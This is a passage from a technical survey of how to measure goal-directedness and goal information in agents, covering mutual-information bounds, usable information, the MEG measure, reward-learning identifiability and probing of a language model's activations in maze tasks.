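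With this method, 256 samples were enough to recover 4 bits of information between two variables with 500 dimensions each, because the dependence involved only ten underlying dimensions. When the dependence involved 100 or 500 dimensions, 100,000 samples were too few. Estimates for long trajectories may therefore be feasible if goals affect the trajectories along only a few underlying dimensions.

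### How much a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on every method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from samples. If the bound must hold with 99% confidence whatever the distribution of the data, then with n ≥ 50 samples it will be at most 2 ln n + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. For 1,000 episodes, this limit is 18.8 nats, or about 27 bits.

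The proof uses the birthday paradox. If values come from a list much longer than n², a sample of n will probably contain no repeats. It then looks the same whether the list has a hundred times n² entries or infinitely many. A method that must never overestimate the entropy therefore can't report more than the entropy of the shorter list, which is only 2 ln n plus a constant.

The limit seldom matters for goal information, which can't exceed H(G). Reaching 27 bits would take more than 130 million equally likely goals. The theorem also covers only methods that assume nothing about the distribution, and researchers who draw the goals themselves know the prior.

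Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely goals, and a decoder names the right one in all of 1,000 new episodes. Its error rate is then below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the decoder assigns 99% probability to its guess and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all goals, the Barber–Agakov bound certifies more than 99 bits of information about the goal.

### Observers with limited computation

The decoder that only counted visits gave a poor estimate of Shannon information, but its score correctly describes what an observer who can only count visits could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a definition. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer can use. H_V(G) is the smallest average of log₂ 1/f(G) that any rule f in V achieves without seeing the record, and H_V(G | X) is the smallest average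 with it. The usable information is

I_V(X → G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Usable information can increase through processing. Suppose an agent walks through two rooms, each with a left and a right door. It picks the first door at random, then takes the door on the same side if its goal is A and on the other side if its goal is B. The goals are equally likely, so the two choices together give 1 bit of information about the goal, while either choice alone gives none.

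Now suppose the observer can only give points for each door and convert the total into a probability, as in logistic regression. No choice of points helps her, so her usable information is zero. If a clerk looks at the same two doors and writes down "same" or "different", her usable information rises to 1 bit, while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which makes a message readable without adding Shannon information.

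Shannon information measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power could learn from a record if she knew all the relevant probabilities. It matters if someone wants to show that a goal is hidden from everyone. If a person has to watch a robot and decide when to step in, the relevant measure is usable information, which is how much a particular kind of observer can learn from the record in its present form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction for the internal representations of learning systems, which can hold a lot of information in a form that a simple model can't use.

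The ranking of records still holds for usable information if the observer can compute the summaries herself. This means that for every rule she can apply to a summary, V must contain a rule that computes the summary from the full record and then applies the original rule to it. The observer in the example fails this condition because she can't compare the two doors.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided V is not too complex and its rules avoid extreme probabilities. Usable information can also be measured for a single episode. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), the single-episode value can be negative, which means the model would have predicted better without the record.

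### Continuous states and goals

Modirshanechi and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot's position can be any point in a range. Suppose a robot's goal is a random point on a one-metre track and it always stops exactly there. Recording its position to the nearest 10 cm gives about 3.32 bits of goal information, to the nearest centimetre 6.64 bits, and to the nearest millimetre 9.97 bits.

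This increase has no limit. McAllester and Stratos note that the mutual information between continuous variables is the least upper bound of the values obtained from all ways of dividing them into bins. Here that bound is infinite, so the final position, the state sequence and the full trajectory all contain infinite information about the goal. The inequality still holds but no longer distinguishes between them.

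Noise makes the value finite. With a random error of standard deviation 1 cm, the robot's final position holds about 4.6 bits of information about the goal, and halving the error adds about 1 bit. The result therefore depends mostly on the size of the error or of the bins. Foresti and colleagues list sensitivity to small amounts of noise as one of the basic obstacles to estimating mutual information.

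With finitely many goals, the information can't exceed H(G), but it still depends on how precisely behaviour is measured. If a robot stops a micrometre further along for one of two equally likely goals, its exact position gives 1 bit about the goal, while a measurement with an error of 1 mm gives almost nothing. Unless the instruments already set a limit, it seems sensible to choose the precision to suit the task. If stopping within 5 cm counts as success, differences of a micrometre are irrelevant.

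The records also need compatible precision. Suppose the robot jumps to its goal in one step and stays there. A researcher who records the final position to the nearest centimetre but the path to the nearest 10 cm will find 6.64 bits of information about the goal in the endpoint and 3.32 in the path. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the endpoint recorded to the nearest centimetre can't be computed from a path recorded to the nearest 10 cm.

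### Bounds that carry over to other records

A valid lower bound on the information a feature carries about the goal is also a valid lower bound for the full record, even when the estimates are in the wrong order. If the final state carries at least 0.8 bits, so does the full trajectory, even if a decoder for the trajectory scored only 0.3 bits. Researchers can therefore try several features and use the highest lower bound for the full record. Choosing the feature on one set of episodes and computing the bound on another keeps chance differences between the scores from inflating the result.

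An upper bound on the goal information in the full trajectory also applies to the trajectory's features. Researchers who can read a Markov policy's action probabilities can obtain an upper bound for the trajectory by adding up I(G; A_t | S_t) over all steps, as explained earlier. A low decoder score does not provide an upper bound, because a better decoder might find more information.

To show that the path reveals more about the goal than the endpoint does, a researcher needs a lower bound on the path's information about the goal that exceeds an upper bound on the endpoint's. Two decoder scores are not enough, because both are lower bounds.

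### The satisfaction floor

The bound for overlapping goals, which gave 0.85 bits in the café example, requires no trained decoder. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it the satisfaction floor, and researchers can estimate it from logs of past episodes. It depends on only two proportions. P is the proportion of episodes that satisfied the goal the agent was pursuing, and Q is the proportion that satisfy a new goal drawn independently from the same prior:

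I(G; S_1:K) ≥ P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)].

If all goals are equally likely, Q is the K/N of the earlier formula. The earlier proof also works for any other prior.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has 20 equally likely tasks. In a log of 1,000 episodes, it completed its assigned task 70% of the time, and an average episode satisfied two of the 20 tasks. P is then 0.7 and Q is 0.1, so the floor is

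0.7 log₂ 7 + 0.3 log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.49 bits.

Allowing for sampling error in both proportions reduces this to 0.99 bits with 95% confidence. The maximum is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits.

The calculation needs a fixed list of possible goals, a rule for where each episode begins and ends, and these labels:

- the goal that the agent was pursuing in each episode;
- whether the episode satisfied that goal;
- whether it satisfied each of the other goals, or at least one drawn at random.

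A program can supply the last two labels if the goals are precisely defined, such as entering a particular room. The first label must come from something other than the outcome. Suppose an agent wanders into one of four rooms at random, and annotators assume it meant to enter that room. Then P is 1 and Q is 0.25, so the floor is 2 bits, although the true goal information is zero.

The floor is also positive when P is lower than Q, so researchers should report P and Q along with it. For example, if the delivery robot never completed its assigned task but always completed two others, the floor would be log₂(20/18) ≈ 0.15 bits.

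Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive their lower bound from the Barber–Agakov bound. Their decoder has a single adjustable weight and uses only which goals an episode satisfied, not the route or timing, so the lower bound may be far below the true value. They recommend using the lower bound to monitor deployed systems but not to train them, because rewarding a system based on this measurement makes the measurement unreliable.

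## Can these measures be applied to an agent whose goal nobody assigned?

To calculate goal information, a researcher needs a list of possible goals, a prior over them, and a description of how the agent would behave under each one. Modirshanechi and colleagues stipulate the list and the prior. For a fox in a garden, no list is given, and researchers can observe only how it actually behaves because they can't assign it a different goal.

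A researcher can draw up a list herself, but the result then depends on the list. Suppose the fox would go to the bin for any kind of food and under the shed for shelter, unless it wanted some other shelter in particular. If all the goals on a list are equally likely, the fox's destination gives:

| Candidate goals | Goal information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Staying alive | 0 |
| Food; shelter | 1 |
| Chicken; bread; fruit; shelter | 0.811 |
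| Food; shelter under the shed; under the hedge; in the woodpile | 2 |

The third list gives less than the second because it changes the prior. Three of its four goals are kinds of food, so the probability of food rises from 1/2 to 3/4. To separate the effect of the prior from the effect of splitting goals, let C be the coarse goal (food or shelter) and G the finer one. Since G determines C,

I(G; X) = I(C; X) + I(G; X | C).

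If food keeps its probability of 1/2, splitting it into three kinds leaves the total at 1 bit, because the fox goes to the same bin for all three, which makes the last term zero. As long as the coarse goals keep their probabilities, splitting them never reduces goal information, and increases it only if the agent behaves differently for the finer goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that this dependence on the prior and the list limits their results, and they don't consider goals outside the list. If the fox came to look for a mate, for example, none of the four figures describes what it was doing.

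### How well does one goal explain one policy?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well some goal would explain a single policy. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. MEG represents a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number.

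For a given utility function U, they consider every average utility that some policy could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves it. The resulting set, Π_U, covers every level of competence at pursuing U. They then take the policy π′ in this set that best predicts the agent's actual decisions and compare it with random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of the average of Σ [log π′(a | s) − log(1/N_A)].

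The sum runs over the agent's decisions, N_A is the number of available actions, and the average is over the behaviour of the actual policy π.

In the paper's example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Under the policies in Π_U, the probability of each move is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), and with β = ln 2 the probability of going towards the cheese is exactly 80%. The average logarithm of the probability this policy assigns to the mouse's move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

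MEG works for an agent with only one goal, because it compares the agent with random behaviour rather than with the same agent pursuing other goals. The thermostat stuck at 18 degrees has zero goal information. But if it could bring the room to any of eight temperatures and always brings it to 18, its MEG is log₂ 8 = 3 bits for a utility function that rewards only 18 degrees. A faulty thermostat that always brings the room to 17 has a MEG of 0.19 bits for the same function.

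MEG doesn't always separate success from failure. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always goes to it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

If the utility function is unknown, the measure is the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of a chosen target variable. If the target is the room's temperature, the class includes a function that rewards 17 degrees, so the faulty thermostat also scores 3 bits.

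### The choice of target variable

MacDermott and colleagues prove a result about target variables that resembles the data-processing inequality. Suppose the agent's decisions D can affect a variable T only through another variable S, so that D and T are independent given S. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

Replacing any utility function of T with its average value given S leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged. Π_U therefore stays the same, and the new function of S explains the agent's decisions equally well. So if an agent can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

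The measure is useless if the target is the agent's own actions. Any deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. An agent that presses buttons that do nothing would look perfectly goal-directed, just as its full trajectory could identify its goal completely. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend targets that exclude the actions. But if the researcher omits the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also depend on whether she records a variable in two categories or many.

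One of their experiments shows that the best explanation of an agent's behaviour can differ from the goal the researchers set. The agent had to cross a windy 4 × 10 grid to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four, the optimal policy's MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies would do well by accident. But when they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, MEG stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the true reward did.

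To measure MEG, the researcher must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, because a recording of the agent's behaviour is not enough. The score depends on which states the agent visits, so two policies that differ only in their first action can get very different scores.

### Is there an objective answer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model could fit equally well.

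Their main argument is that any description of a goal can be made more specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Researchers can test only some of these possibilities by changing the environment, for example by offering bread instead. This is the same problem as the fox's list, and utility functions don't solve it.

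They also consider a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, and MEG is zero whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that MEG measures the evidence for a goal. With no cheese in the grid, the mouse's movements provide no evidence about whether it wants any.

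The objection about other agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese and each tries to anticipate the other, each mouse's best policy depends on what the other does. A researcher must then add assumptions from game theory, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the agent would help, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, but this doesn't show that the weights lack the information, since the classifier may have failed to extract it. A network's answers to a fixed set of questions are a function of its weights, so if the answers reveal which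 task it learned, then by the data-processing inequality the weights must hold at least as much information about the task.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. This seems right, and it applies to goal information too. A researcher can use the same target variable and class of utility functions before and after training to test whether an agent has become easier to predict as a pursuer of those utilities. Some conclusions don't depend on these choices. The ranking of records holds for every list of goals and every prior, and MEG is zero for every utility function of a variable the agent can't affect.

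### Reward functions that the data can't tell apart

In reward learning, a program tries to infer a reward function from data, such as demonstrations by an expert or a person's choices between pairs of trajectories. Even with unlimited data, several reward functions may fit equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) ranks sources of data by which reward functions they cannot distinguish.

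They treat a source as a function f that assigns to each reward function R the data it would produce, f(R). These data may be a whole probability distribution, which corresponds to having unlimited samples. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, any two reward functions that f can't tell apart also look the same under g. If g can be computed from f, this condition always holds, because identical inputs to a calculation give identical results. Skalse and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 2.3, and it is the counterpart of the data-processing inequality without probabilities.

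For a finite set of reward functions, ranking sources by ambiguity is equivalent to ranking them by information under all priors at once, so the ranking doesn't require choosing a prior. If f is no more ambiguous than g, then g(R) is a function of f(R), so I(R; g(R)) ≤ I(R; f(R)) under every prior. Otherwise, there are two reward functions that f confuses and g distinguishes. Under a prior that gives each of them probability 1/2, f provides 0 bits of information about R and g provides 1 bit.

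Some sources, like some records of behaviour, can't be ranked against each other. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone. This was also true of the final state and the first-visit vector in the earlier example with four paths.

Noisy choices can reveal more about a person's goal than perfect ones. In a common model, a person choosing between two trajectories picks the better one 73% of the time if its total reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. With enough repetitions, the error rate therefore reveals how much better one trajectory is, while choices made without mistakes reveal only which is better. This advantage depends on unlimited data and a correct model of the errors.

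Of the sources compared, an optimal agent's behaviour is one of the most ambiguous about its reward function. This is harmless if someone only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, because every reward function that fits the behaviour will do. It can matter a great deal if the environment changes. For example, pressing a button might take an agent to room A or room B with equal probability. The agent may receive no reward in either room, or +10 for arriving in A and −10 for arriving in B. Pressing is worth zero on average under both reward functions, so an optimal agent behaves the same way under each. If the button is rewired so that it always leads to A, pressing is worth 0 under the first reward function and 10 under the second.

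Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour may imply any average reward for the affected actions. An observer who has watched an agent in only one environment may therefore know very little about what it would pursue in another.

### Goal information inside the agent

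A neural network turns its input into a series of internal numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, built an agent in which all information about the goal has to pass through an internal code Z. One part of the network computes Z from the state and the goal, and another chooses the action from the state and Z. Given the state, G → Z → A is a Markov chain, so

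I(G; A | S) ≤ I(G; Z | S).

Goyal and colleagues penalised the information in the code, which limited how much the actions depended on the goal. Their agents, trained in mazes with two rooms, learned to solve mazes with ten small rooms almost perfectly, while ordinary agents solved fewer than half.

The same reasoning applies to any network if Z_t includes every route by which the goal can affect the action at step t. Together with the accounting identity for the full trajectory, this gives

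I(G; τ_K) = Σ I(G; A_t | τ_t) ≤ Σ I(G; Z_t | τ_t).

The inequality at each step can fail if the history, τ_t, is left out. For example, the code might record only whether a random state matches the goal, as the action did in the earlier counterexample with pure noise. The code alone then holds no information about the goal, but an agent that combines it with the state can still announce the goal.

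*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the complete input to a deterministic model determines its activations, so the activations can't hold more information about the goal than the input does. They must also hold at least as much as the action does.

An agent's activations may hold much more information about its goal than its action uses. If someone tells an agent to go left or right but it always goes left, its activations can still store the instruction, which would be 1 bit of goal information, while its action would hold none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, describes such unused information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing. A probe, a small model trained to predict something from activations, can show that information is present but not that the network relies on it.

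Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this difference with a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by their effect on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The first two figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

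Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some activations affected the model's answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a maze and had to move one step at a time to a goal square. The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten attempts per grid, for a total of 3,000 episodes.

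The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 67% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model responded to the task rather than incidental features of the layout.

The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the activations at the last three tokens (pieces of text, such as words or symbols) of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position, but also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%.

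Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. But the real grid explained the model's moves better overall, since 87% of moves were optimal on it and 82.5% were optimal on the decoded maps. Some wrong moves would also look right on any map that misplaced the goal slightly. Comparing the decoded maps with maps that contain random errors of the same size would show how much of the 58% is due to chance.

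To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced its activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers changed the move if the replacement covered the description of the grid or the token just before the answer.

This is consistent with the inequality, which requires that the goal affect the action only through the measured activations. The activations at the last three tokens of the prompt don't meet this condition, because the model can also attend to the tokens that describe the grid. A single layer's activations meet it only if they are taken at every position in the text. The inequality therefore doesn't guarantee that the decoded activations hold as much information about the goal as the model's move does, and changing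 them may not affect the move.

The probe also needed examples in which the researchers already knew where the goal was, so it couldn't have discovered a goal that nobody had thought to label. Decoding activations therefore still requires a list of candidate goals.

Arghal and colleagues came closer to detecting an unassigned goal when they changed the environment instead. They placed a key in mazes with no door to open. The model still picked it up in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Nobody had told it to collect useless keys, and the researchers detected the attraction without a prior over goals, but they had to suspect that keys might matter before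 they could test for it.
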